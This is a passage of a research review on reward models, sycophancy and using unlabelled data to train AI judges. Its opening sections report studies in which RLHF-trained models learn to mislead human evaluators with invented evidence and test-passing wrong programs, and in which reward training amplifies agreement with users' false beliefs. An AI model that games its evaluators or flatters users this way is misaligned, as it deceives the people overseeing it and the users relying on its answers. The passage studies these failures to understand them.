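A policy adapted to a mistaken judge should win more approval than the quality of its outputs deserves. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to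 test it.

The researchers used two reward models for the stories, one based on general human preferences between chatbots and one based on judgments of arguments about such stories. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely rose in any. The table also shows how often evaluators approved wrong outputs, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

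| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained on true correctness, which improved correctness and made the model's wrong outputs mislead people far less often.

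They also tried a type of probe that had identified deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.3%. It did little better than chance on programs from their trained model. This may be because the errors in those programs were not attempts to deceive. Training had favored programs that pass simple tests, and some of those programs were wrong in ways that simple tests miss.

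Critics who examined the code argued that the set-up was unrealistic. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the policy received only the first few hundred during training, and these usually did not contain the answer. The reward models received none of the story and could score only how convincing the argument sounded. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. The length limit also cut off roughly 30% of the programming problems.

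The critics repeated the story experiment with the general reward model. They used a language model that could handle longer texts, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. This time correctness rose along with the reward. When they took the text away, correctness was much lower but did not decline during training as it had in their run of the original code, so the missing text may not fully explain that decline. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models for the other two cases. The original researchers replied that shortened texts are common in practice, and that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check it.

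The disputed experiment is still reasonable evidence that a policy adapts to a judge who can't check its claims, since the reward models couldn't check them. It is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect when the judge has the relevant information.

### Which errors training amplifies

Later work explains when training makes a judge's bias worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user's false beliefs. They start from the same formula for the best policy. Suppose the starting policy agrees with the false belief in a share p of its answers. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the answers that agree and m₀ the average over those that don't. After training, the share that agree is

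p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀),

which is larger than p exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If m₁ is twice m₀, for example, a share of 20% rises to 33%, but a share of 1% rises only to 2%. A policy that is already confident of the truth therefore has little to lose from a biased judge. With a weak penalty, however, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can make m₁ larger than m₀ even if the judge gives corrections a higher score on average.

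To find out how often real reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. They generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score. The reward therefore sometimes disagreed with the clean label, though on most prompts it was higher for the corrections.

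They then split the prompts by the direction of this bias and had the reward model choose the best of N answers to each. As N grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less often on the rest. The same reward model therefore moved outputs away from the truth on some prompts and towards it on others. Someone who saw only the shift in outputs could infer which answers the reward model preferred, but would need other evidence to tell the two groups of prompts apart.

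Much the same is true of the correction Shapira and colleagues propose, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. In the example where m₁ is twice m₀ and β = 1, a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, would return the share to 20%. But applying the penalty requires knowing which beliefs are false, which means having some information about the clean label.

Part of the bias appears to come from people. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and others (2024), who found that human evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, since a mistaken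 user would then prefer answers that repeat the mistake.

### Text that people had already selected

Even without reward training, a model learns from text that people have selected. Authors discard drafts, editors reject manuscripts, and readers share what they like. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse a similar process for AI-generated images. The image generator Midjourney offers a user four pictures, the user picks one to enlarge, and only the enlarged pictures go into a dataset that a later model may train on.

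Suppose that a person chooses among K candidates, picking each with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) measures how much the person likes it. As K grows, the distribution of the chosen items approaches

p(x) · exp(r(x)) / Z,

where p is the distribution of the candidates. This is the formula for reward training with β = 1. If the three outputs in the earlier example were drafts, choosing between two drafts at a time would change the shares from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to about (0.477, 0.415, 0.108). Choosing among very many would give (0.360, 0.587, 0.053), exactly as reward training did.

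Repeating the process strengthens the effect. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of choosing among many candidates and retraining on the choices are equivalent to reward training with β = 1/t. After five rounds, about 99% of the outputs in the example would be B, the selector's favorite, although A is better. Mixing data from the original source into each round keeps the model closer to where it started.

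The parallel gives a reason to expect ordinary text to contain information about quality. If editors reject false statements more often than true ones, a model trained on what they publish will tend to favor true ones. This is one way for the true answer T to influence what a model learns. But people select whatever text they like, so they can keep a misconception they share as easily as a fact.

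Recovering the selectors' preferences from human text would also be much harder than recovering them from a trained policy, because the calculation requires the distribution before selection, and most rejected drafts disappear. Selectors also disagree. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) considers a process in which each choice follows one of two reward functions, and the resulting distribution is a weighted average of what the two would produce separately. Suppose that two kinds of article are equally common among submissions, and that two editors with equal influence have equally strong but opposite preferences between them. The published articles would then be split evenly, just as they would be without any selection.

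## Does causal direction decide whether unlabelled data help?

The arguments so far rely on the prediction that extra unlabelled examples may improve predictions if the label causes the input or something else causes both, but should not help if the input causes the label. Researchers have tested this on published results from ordinary prediction tasks, where the causal direction is usually easier to settle than for labels such as "correct" or "helpful".

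### Re-analysing old benchmarks

Schölkopf and colleagues tested this in 2012 on results that three other groups had published. They sorted the datasets by hand into three categories. A dataset was "anticausal/confounded" if any input was an effect of the label or shared an unobserved cause with it. It was causal if some inputs caused the label and none was related to it in either of those ways. Datasets they couldn't place were "unclear". In practice they relaxed the rule and called a dataset causal if they believed the link between inputs and label came mainly from the inputs causing the label.

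Only four of the classification datasets were causal, one of eight in the first collection and three of 26 in the second. Unlabelled data did not significantly improve results on any of the four. They helped on most of the anticausal/confounded datasets in the first collection and on several in the second. Four datasets are too few to support a general conclusion. In the first collection, the methods also had access to the test inputs during training, which might have helped them regardless of causal direction.

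The clearest result came from 31 datasets where the task was to predict a number. Before analysing the results, the researchers classified seven of these as anticausal and nine as causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the lowest value their test can give with seven datasets). The nine causal datasets showed no evidence of a benefit (p = 0.6523), but nine may well be too few to reveal a small one. The researchers also did not test whether the two groups differed from each other.

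### A hundred results on language tasks

Jin and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2021 with 105 published results on language tasks, taken from a 2013 review and public leaderboards. They classified each result as causal or anticausal, mainly by whether the input or the label came first. Unlabelled data improved performance by an average of 0.04 points in the 55 causal cases (standard deviation 4.23) and 1.70 points in the 50 anticausal ones (standard deviation 2.05). Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference (p = 0.011).

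Causal direction was still a poor guide to any single result. We calculate from the published averages and standard deviations that it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the gains. If both sets of gains followed bell curves, a random anticausal case would show a larger gain than a random causal case about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if direction made no difference. The average for the causal cases is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.1 to 1.2 points, so the true average could be a modest gain.

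Jin and colleagues warn that selection bias may have affected the comparison. Researchers tend to publish methods that work, which would inflate both averages, and they may have put more effort into some tasks than others. Some of the gap could also come from the type of task. Summarising and parsing, which count as causal, require long or structured answers, whereas sentiment classification, which counts as anticausal, only requires choosing from a short list.

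The independence of cause and mechanism also suggests that a rule for predicting effects from causes should still work when the causes change. If so, a judge trained on one policy's outputs should also work on the next policy's. Jin and colleagues looked at methods that adapt a trained model to a new subject area using a few labels from that area. The average gain over an unadapted model was 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 in 11 anticausal ones. They read this as support for the principle, but the result is ambiguous, because if the rule stayed the same, the unadapted model should already have done well, leaving less to gain.

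### Experiments with a known direction

To control the causal direction, Jin and colleagues made a cipher that replaces each English letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. Applying the cipher twice restores the original, so English and cipher text are symmetrical. They then corrupted one of the two at random, by masking, moving or inserting words and characters, and treated the corrupted version as the effect. They trained a model to translate in each direction, with and without a second training task that used unlabelled text. The table shows its BLEU scores, which measure overlap with the correct translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

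| Corrupted text | Translation task | Labelled data only | Gain from unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | English to cipher (causal) | 19.20 | 1.84 |
| Cipher | Cipher to English (anticausal) | 7.75 | 38.02 |
| English | Cipher to English (causal) | 17.08 | 4.05 |
| English | English to cipher (anticausal) | 7.97 | 38.01 |

Switching which text was corrupted also switched which task benefited, so the result doesn't depend on whether the model has to write English or cipher. But the size of the gap depends a lot on the experiment's design. The second training task was to restore corrupted text, which is most of what the anticausal translator has to do. The causal translator has to reproduce random corruption, which it can't learn to predict however much data it trains on.

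Jin and colleagues also tested the independence assumption directly. If cause and mechanism share no information, the shortest description of a dataset should describe the causes first and then the effects in terms of the causes. Nobody can compute the shortest description, so they estimated its length with language and translation models. They trained each model on a small part of the data, counted the bits it needed to encode the next part, and repeated this with larger and larger parts.

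The data were six sets of translated sentences whose original language was known. In five of the six, describing the original first took fewer bits. For English text translated into Spanish, for example, it took 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 when the translation was described first. If each order were equally likely to take fewer bits, describing the original first would still take fewer in at least five of six sets 11% of the time.

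The results look weaker when grouped by language pair. For English and Spanish, and for Spanish and French, the shorter description started with the original language. For English and French, it started with English regardless of which language was the original, which suggests a difference between the languages rather than between cause and effect. Jin and colleagues suggest that the small dataset, or a common cause such as shared grammar and meaning, may explain the exception.

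They add that the independence assumption can fail if two mechanisms have evolved together. A policy trained on a judge's verdicts fits this description well, so evidence from human translators may not apply to it.

### What the theory requires

Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, turned the contrast into a theorem. Suppose that a learner has m labelled and n unlabelled examples, and that there are k possible inputs and k′ possible labels. The learner's excess error, compared with someone who knows the true probabilities, shrinks in proportion to

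k/m if the input causes the label, and (k′ + 1)/(m + n) if the label causes the input.

The number of unlabelled examples appears only in the second expression. However, the theorem assumes that the input and label have no common cause, and that the learner already knows the mathematical form of each distribution. In the anticausal case, it also requires that only one set of parameter values can produce the distribution of inputs, which Wu and colleagues call a strong condition.

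A numerical example from their paper shows how much this knowledge contributes. We can read its four categories as four kinds of output.

| Kind of output | Share of good outputs | Share of bad outputs | Share of an unlabelled sample that is half good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| D | 40% | 10% | 25% |

The learner is given some relationships between these percentages, but not the percentages themselves. One is that B's share exceeds A's by 25 points among good outputs and by 55 points among bad ones. In the unlabelled sample the gap is 40 points, halfway between the two, so half of the outputs must be good. Similar relationships give the remaining percentages. The learner can then calculate, without labels, that outputs of kind D are good 80% of the time.

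Without the relationships, a learner could not identify the labels from unlabelled outputs. The sample supplies only three independent numbers, since the four shares must add up to 100%, but there are seven unknowns: three for the good outputs, three for the bad ones and one for the proportion that are good. The label causes the output with or without the relationships, but the learner can identify the labels from unlabelled outputs only if it already knows something about how the label affects the output.

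Prior assumptions matter in the causal direction too, as the example of the two learners and the answer lengths showed. Assuming a link between cause and mechanism can also slow learning from labelled examples, as a prior of this kind did in the experiments in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (Geiger and Kern, 2025).

### Overlapping classes

Even if the learner knows the right form, unlabelled examples may be worth little. Țifrea, Yüce and colleagues (2023), in *Can semi-supervised learning use all the data effectively?*, studied a simple anticausal case. Two equally common labels produce two bell-shaped clouds of inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and a centre at distance s from the midpoint between them. With enough data, the best achievable excess error is proportional to

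e^(−s²/2) · d / (s · n_l + s³ · n_u),

where d is the number of input dimensions, n_l the number of labelled examples and n_u the number of unlabelled ones. Comparing the two terms in the denominator shows that an unlabelled example is worth about s² labelled ones, if we ignore constant factors.

| Distance s | Error rate of the best possible rule | Unlabelled examples worth one labelled example |
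|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 100 |

A company that can generate a million outputs cheaply might accept even the last of these rates. Making the wrong assumption about the clouds is a bigger danger. When s is 1 or less, the clouds merge into a single hump that peaks exactly on the boundary between the two labels. A method that looks for a gap between clusters would therefore put the boundary in the wrong place, even though the label caused every input. The assumption that favored world A in the example of the 100 answers, "kind reveals quality", would fail here in the same way.

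Țifrea and colleagues also compared combined methods with two simpler strategies. One learns from the labelled examples alone. The other finds the clouds without labels and uses the labels only to match each cloud to a class. No combined method can reduce the error at a faster rate than the better of these two, although some beat both by a constant factor in experiments.

Unlabelled examples can also make predictions worse. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2020) describes a proof by Krijthe and Loog (2018) that covers a broad family of classifiers. The proof shows that, under mild conditions, the unlabelled examples could always have true labels for which a method that uses those examples does worse on them than ordinary supervised learning.

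### Gains in the causal direction

Mey and Loog also explain how unlabelled examples can help when P(X) carries no information about P(Y | X). The goal is usually a low average error, and the average depends on which inputs are common.

Suppose answers are good if they have between 100 and 300 words and bad otherwise, but a crude judge can use only one length limit, so it must approve either everything over 100 words or everything under 300. If 10% of the policy's answers are under 100 words and 30% are over 300, approving everything over 100 gives the wrong verdict on 30% of answers, and approving everything under 300 gives the wrong verdict on 10%. The judge could use a sample of unlabelled answers to choose the better limit. The sample would not help it learn what makes an answer good, and a judge that could use both limits would not need the sample.

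### When the record includes the user's reaction

A company that keeps its chat logs also has the user's next message, which can be an effect of the answer's quality. If E stands for this reaction, the causal view's graph becomes

X → Y → E,

with the prompt Q influencing both X and Y. There may also be an arrow from X to E, because users react to length and tone as well as quality. Predicting Y from X and E together is partly causal and partly anticausal.

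*Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* analyses this mixed case. The distribution of outputs is still uninformative about the label, but the distribution of reactions to a given output is not:

P(E | Q, X) = Σ P(Y = y | Q, X) · P(E | Q, X, Y = y), summed over the possible labels y.

Predicting the label from the output and the reaction requires both factors in the sum, so a large log of unlabelled conversations can help estimate them.

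A log like this could distinguish the two worlds in the example of the 100 answers. Suppose a small labelled sample shows that users thank the assistant for 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, whatever their length. We would then expect thanks for 16 of the 20 long answers in world A, where they are good, and for four in world B, where they are bad. But if users dislike long answers even when they are good, they might thank the assistant for only four in world A as well. Their reactions would then have the same bias as the judge and appear to confirm its mistakes.

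The paper's conditional cluster assumption allows for such differences between outputs. The assumption is that, once the output is taken into account, reactions in the same cluster share a label. For example, a brief "ok" might be normal after a technical answer but a sign of disappointment after a friendly one.

The paper tested methods that use this idea on two medical datasets, with 20 labelled and 200 unlabelled patients at a time. Compared with ordinary logistic regression, one method raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.9% for diabetes and from 52.6% to 71.9% for heart disease. But on heart disease, a standard method that ignored the causal structure did slightly better, at 74.6%.

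Moore and colleagues compared more structures, using simulated data with 40 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples. For each structure, the table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the better of their two methods gained over a classifier trained on the labelled examples alone.

| Available inputs | Gain from unlabelled data | Gain if all the labels were known |
|---|---|---|
| Causes of the label only | 0.2 | 4.8 |
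| Effects of the label only | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| Causes and effects, linked only through the label | 16.2 | 22.2 |
| Causes and effects, with a direct link as well | 9.5 | 18.3 |

Unlabelled data gave almost none of the possible gain when only causes were available, but about half or more when effects were available too. A chat log resembles the third row if users react only to quality, and the fourth if they also react to length or tone. Real logs would probably bring smaller gains, because the researchers built their methods around the same causal graphs that produced the simulated data. On two real datasets, the gains were about 2 points each, out of a possible 4.5 for breast cancer data and 6.4 for cell measurements.

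The same analysis applies to the intention view, even without a user reaction. If the prompt influences the policy's aim, and the prompt and aim together shape the output, then the prompt is a cause of the label and the output is an effect. The useful information is in P(X | Q), so a company should look for clusters among answers to the same prompt. Clusters across all prompts might only separate topics, such as cooking and programming.

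### A common cause is enough

Unlabelled data can also help when neither the input nor the label causes the other. Suppose the company uses two versions of its policy and doesn't record which one wrote each program. One version puts comments above the code and writes correct programs 90% of the time. The other puts comments at the ends of lines and writes correct programs 40% of the time. Comment placement and correctness both depend on the version, but neither affects the other. A large unlabelled sample would still show two clusters of comment style, and experts could check a few programs from each to find out which cluster is correct less often.

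In symbols, let S be the comment style and H the unrecorded version. Then

P(S) = Σ P(S | H = h) · P(H = h), and P(Y | S) = Σ P(Y | S, H = h) · P(H = h | S), both summed over the versions h.

By Bayes' rule, P(H | S) depends on P(S | H) and P(H), which also determine P(S). The distribution of styles can therefore carry information about how style relates to correctness. The true answer T has a similar role in majority voting, where training on unlabelled answers made the votes more accurate. But a common cause does not guarantee that unlabelled data will help. If both versions were right equally often, the clusters would carry no information about correctness.

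The example also shows that judged outputs can be hard to classify by causal direction. Schölkopf and colleagues wrote down a strict rule that makes a dataset "anticausal/confounded" if even one input shares a cause with the label, so these programs would be in that class because of their comments. Under the relaxed rule they used in practice, the programs would probably count as causal, because the code is what makes a program correct. Which classification is more useful depends on the judge. A judge that can run a complete set of tests doesn't need comment style, but it may be some of the best evidence available to a model that can't follow the code.

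## Do unlabelled outputs make better judges?

Several teams have trained AI judges, mostly reward models, both with and without unlabelled outputs. Most of the judges were better when trained with them. The reason is harder to establish, because extra text can help a model in ways that don't depend on any link between P(X) and P(Y | X).

### Learning from a weaker judge

An early experiment comes closest to the company's situation, because its labels came from a weak judge. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a strong language model on a weaker model's verdicts about replies to ChatGPT users. They measured success by

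performance gap recovered = (student − weak judge) / (ceiling − weak judge),

where "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the weak verdicts, and "ceiling" is its accuracy after learning from human preferences.

The student did relatively poorly when trained on the verdicts alone. In one variant, the researchers first trained it to predict the text of all the replies, good and bad, without labels. This raised the share of the gap that the student recovered by about 10–20% (presumably percentage points). The share reached about 30–40% when they also used true labels to decide when to stop training, which a company without such labels couldn't do.

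The extra step also helped models trained on human preferences, so the researchers gave the ceiling model the same step. Even with this adjustment, a rise in the share of the gap recovered doesn't show that the unlabelled replies helped the student overcome the weak judge's errors. Suppose the weak judge is right 60% of the time, the student 61% and the ceiling model 70%, so the student recovers 10% of the gap. If the extra step makes both the student and the ceiling model 2 points more accurate, the student recovers 3 of 12 points, or 25%, although it has gained no more than the ceiling model.

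Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the student could have learned from those replies. They suggest using only replies from weaker models but leave that for future work.

### Reading answers before judging them

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a similar first step on a larger scale in *GRAM*. They took 400,000 pairs of answers from a preference dataset, hid the labels and trained a language model to write both answers given the prompt. They then trained it on labelled pairs to name the better answer. With 8 billion parameters, the model's accuracy on RewardBench was 85.1%, compared with 80.0% for a model of the same size trained only on labelled pairs. With 3 billion parameters, the figures were 83.6% and 78.8%.

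These gains include the effect of label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. Without it, the smaller model still reached 82.1%, so 3.3 points of its 4.8-point gain came from the unlabelled step alone. If both steps used the same pairs, as the description suggests, the unlabelled step added no new outputs. The benefit would then come from a second way of learning from the same text rather than from a larger sample of P(X).

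Another experiment varied the topic of the unlabelled text. Each model learned to judge summaries from 5,000 labelled pairs, and all but one were first trained on 100,000 unlabelled pairs.

| Unlabelled text | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| General, with summaries removed | 67.4% |
| General, including summaries | 71.6% |
| Summaries only | 74.7% |

About 60% of the largest gain (10.9 of 18.2 points) appeared even when the unlabelled text contained no summaries, so that part can't come from the distribution of summaries. The model without unlabelled text was barely better than chance, so some of the improvement may come from practice at handling two answers at once. The remaining 7.3 points depended on summaries in the unlabelled text, but they could come from familiarity with summaries in general as easily as from a link between how common a summary is and how good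 it is.

### Recognising which policy wrote an output

A more ambitious method trains a judge to recognise whether two texts came from the same policy. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the formula for calculating rewards from a trained policy and treats a reward as a measure of the difference between two policies. Its method, POLAR, takes three continuations of the same text, two by one policy and one by another. The judge learns to score the pair by the same policy higher than a mixed pair, so no one has to label which continuation is better.

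The researchers generated about 3.6 trillion tokens with 184 policies, then trained the judge on about 150,000 prompts, each with three outputs that people had ranked. The trained judge compares an output with a reference answer, which in the tests was the top-ranked answer. POLAR's 7-billion-parameter judge chose the better of two other answers on science and technical questions 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward model.

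Most of that advantage seems to come from the reference answer. The table compares judges trained on the same labelled data. "Accuracy" is how often the judge chose the better answer. "Policy score" is a policy's average score on 20 benchmarks after training with the judge's rewards. The policy scored 56.5 before this training.

| Judge | Accuracy, 1.8B | Policy score, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Policy score, 7B |
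|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.3% | 57.6 | 70.8% | 59.7 |
| Labels and a reference answer | 72.6% | 59.5 | 76.5% | 60.8 |
| Labels, a reference answer and unlabelled pre-training | 74.0% | 62.6 | 76.3% | 63.2 |

For the larger judge, the unlabelled step ran for 175 hours on 912 processors and didn't improve accuracy. It did improve the policies trained with each judge, by 3.1 and 2.4 points. Training the same policy to copy the reference answers left its average score almost unchanged, at 56.4, so simple imitation doesn't explain the gains.

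Before it was trained on any human rankings, the smaller judge chose the better answer 66.3% of the time. Picking the answer closer in meaning to the reference answer, as measured by an OpenAI text-embedding model, worked almost as well, at 65.5%. Recognising the author may therefore have added little beyond measuring similarity to a good answer.

An example from Dou and colleagues shows how a judge's score can mix resemblance to the reference answer with correctness. The question is how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", and the reference answer states in one sentence that there are three. An identical answer scored 0.69. A correct answer that first spelled out the word scored −6.48, and a wrong answer in the reference's wording scored −9.52. The judge ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, but a harmless change of style lowered the score about 70% as much as the error did.

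### Judges that label their own training data

Self-training uses a judge's own verdicts as extra labels. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on a small labelled set. The model then judged the remaining pairs, and they kept only the verdicts it gave a probability of at least 80%. They retrained the model on these verdicts and the original labels, and repeated the process three times. PairRM, a small judging model, started without new labels because it had already been trained to compare answers.

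| Judge | Human labels used | RewardBench before | After self-training | With all the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM | none added | 58.0% | 70.1% | not tested |

Self-training gave Llama 88% of the improvement that the remaining human labels would have given, and Gemma 76%. These gains are large, but the main experiments don't show how much came from the unlabelled pairs and how much from further training. Repeating the original labelled examples for the same number of steps would help separate the two effects.

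Self-training can also preserve a judge's confident errors. In RewardBench, the correct answer tends to be the longer one on ordinary chat questions and the simpler one on hard chat questions. After the first round of labels, Gemma was right on only 36.0% of the hard questions, and self-training left this at 35.7%. Llama also started out wrong more often than right on these questions, but self-training raised its accuracy from 40.8% to 59.2%, so it can sometimes reduce a systematic error. The first-round labels came from existing preference datasets, though, and the errors might be harder to remove if a company started with a cheap judge's verdicts.

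Later methods try to choose the added labels more carefully. *GRAM-R2* (2025) trains a judge to produce reasons along with its labels. *ConsistRM* (2026) combines the judge's current verdicts on a pair with an average of its earlier ones. This resembles voting over samples, except that the votes are spread over training, and it also can't correct an error that the judge makes consistently. *PerSPL* (2026), which learns the preferences of individual users, checks the judge's confidence against real labels after each pass through the data and restarts the reward model from random values before each round.

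*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a judge of individual reasoning steps without step labels or checked final answers. The judge was competitive with judges trained on expert annotations. It didn't always find the exact step that was wrong, but it was still useful for selecting answers and training policies.

### Making the bad examples

Researchers can also create labels by damaging good outputs. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues trained a judge of image captions without any human preferences. They took captions from the web and changed one detail in each, such as "a red fence" to "a blue fence". They then trained a small scoring layer on top of an unchanged vision-language model to score the original above the altered version. They used labelled data only to choose which of the model's internal layers to read.

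With a 32-billion-parameter model, this judge was 6.6 points more accurate than GPT-4o on the benchmark VL-RewardBench. Training the scoring layer on altered captions also worked better than training it on the same number of pairs from a curated set of AI-labelled comparisons, by 2 to 5 points on VL-RewardBench and 3 to 4 points on Multimodal RewardBench.

The method needs no annotator, but it relies on the researchers' knowledge that changing a detail in an accurate caption usually makes it wrong, which is the edit test from the causal view. The method's success is therefore compatible with that view, and doesn't show that quality can be learned from unlabelled captions alone.

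Li and colleagues also give a formula for what such a judge learns. In an idealised version of the training, the best score for an output X is proportional, apart from a constant, to

log(P(X | Q) / P′(X | Q)),

where Q includes the image, P is the distribution of original captions and P′ the distribution of altered ones. The score measures how much more typical an output is of the first source than of the second. Whether that has anything to do with quality depends on how the two sources differ.

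They tested this by training the scoring layer to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images. The human and model captions differ in author, length and style as well as accuracy. Learning to recognise human authorship made the judge bad at assessing accuracy. It was right only 36% of the time on Multimodal RewardBench, which is below chance, and when it chose among a policy's captions, it consistently favored those with more invented content.

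A good benchmark score can hide similar differences. Two judges trained on different kinds of alteration had similar overall accuracy but differed by 6.4 points at detecting invented content. The researchers also retrained the scoring layer on a policy's own captions, using labels from automatic checks. The captions it then selected contained less invented content than the policy's ordinary ones, by 5.1 points on a standard measure, but its accuracy fell on every reward benchmark.

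### Judging without the question

If a judge can do well from the output alone, the output must contain much of what determines its label. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the question from the input of several reward models that judge mathematical solutions, and the scores changed little. They also had the models choose the best of several solutions to each problem, with the question, without it, or with a question from another problem. The table shows the average accuracy of the chosen solutions on four benchmarks.

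| Policy and judge | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B judge, best of 16 | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen, 7B judge, best of 16 | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama, judge of whole solutions, best of 8 | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama, judge of steps, best of 8 | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Without the question, the judges kept between 71% and 93% of the improvement from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, rather than whether it answers the question. But the judges do use a question when they have one. Giving them the wrong question removed at least half of the improvement (last column), and it made selection from Llama's solutions worse than no selection. Changing the numbers in a question also changed the scores substantially.

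A simpler explanation is that a written solution usually repeats the important parts of its question. Anyone who can multiply can tell that "17 × 24 = 398" is wrong without seeing the question. They would also approve "17 × 42 = 714", which is correct arithmetic but the wrong answer if the question was 17 × 24. Judges that read only the output should therefore do well when the policy makes mistakes in its working, and badly when it misreads the question. They should also do worse on requests that an answer doesn't restate, such as a limit on its length.

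These judges were trained on labelled solutions, so the experiment doesn't test whether unlabelled ones help. It does rule out one way a judge could work from the output alone, which is to recognise which policy was better at maths, because all the solutions to a problem came from the same policy.

### Separating the sources of a gain

An improvement from unlabelled outputs could have at least four sources, and each calls for a different control.

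| Possible source | Control | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Better general features | Train for as long on text from unrelated domains | Wang and colleagues removed summaries from the unlabelled text |
| Familiarity with the domain | Use text from the same domain by a policy whose choices are unrelated to the label | None: Wang and colleagues varied the domain but not the policy |
| Recognition of the author | Compare outputs by one policy for the same prompt | Xu and colleagues did this for judges trained on labels; Li and colleagues trained a judge on authorship |
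| A link between P(X) and P(Y \| X) | Keep the domain and author fixed, and change only whether the policy's choices reflect the right answer | None |

The second and fourth controls could share one experiment. A policy would write two collections of explained answers to the same multiple-choice questions. For the first, it would choose its answers as usual, and for the second, it would be given a random option and explain why that option is right. Both collections would cover the same topics in much the same style, but the popularity of an answer would carry information about T, the true answer, only in the first. Researchers could then train two copies of a judge on the same small set of labels, after first training each copy on one of the collections without labels. Any gain from the second collection would come from general features or familiarity with the domain, and any additional gain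 from the first would be evidence of a link.

The separation wouldn't be perfect. A policy may produce more convincing arguments for an answer it would have chosen anyway, so the second collection could still indicate which answer that was. The judge may also have learned much of the same information from human text before the experiment. The comparison would then measure only what the new outputs added, so finding no difference wouldn't mean that P(X) and P(Y | X) were unrelated.

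For the company with the cheap judge, the small set of labels should be that judge's verdicts, and experts should separately check the new judge's results on outputs the cheap judge marked wrongly. An increase in accuracy from 80% to 85% could mean the new judge corrected 5 mistakes in every 100 outputs and made no new ones, or corrected 15 and made 10 new ones.

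## Recovering clean labels from a judge whose errors depend on the output

A company that has only a cheap judge's verdicts must estimate which outputs are good and, at the same time, how the judge goes wrong. If quality helped to produce the outputs, studying them could help with both estimates, because knowing what good outputs have in common would show where the verdicts don't fit that pattern.

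### The transition matrix

Researchers describe a judge's errors with a transition matrix, T(x). Its entry in row i and column j is the chance that output x receives verdict j if its clean label is i:

Tᵢⱼ(x) = P(Ỹ = j | Y = i, X = x).

With two labels, the matrix contains two unknown error rates: a(x), the chance that the judge rejects x if it is good, and b(x), the chance that the judge approves x if it is bad. We could estimate the approval rate closely from a very large number of verdicts on similar outputs, but it depends on three unknowns, the two error rates and the chance that the output is good. Many combinations of the three would give an approval rate of 70%, for example, just as the verdicts on the 100 answers fitted both world A and world B.

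| Chance that the output is good | a(x) | b(x) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | any value | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| 0% | any value | 70% | 70% |

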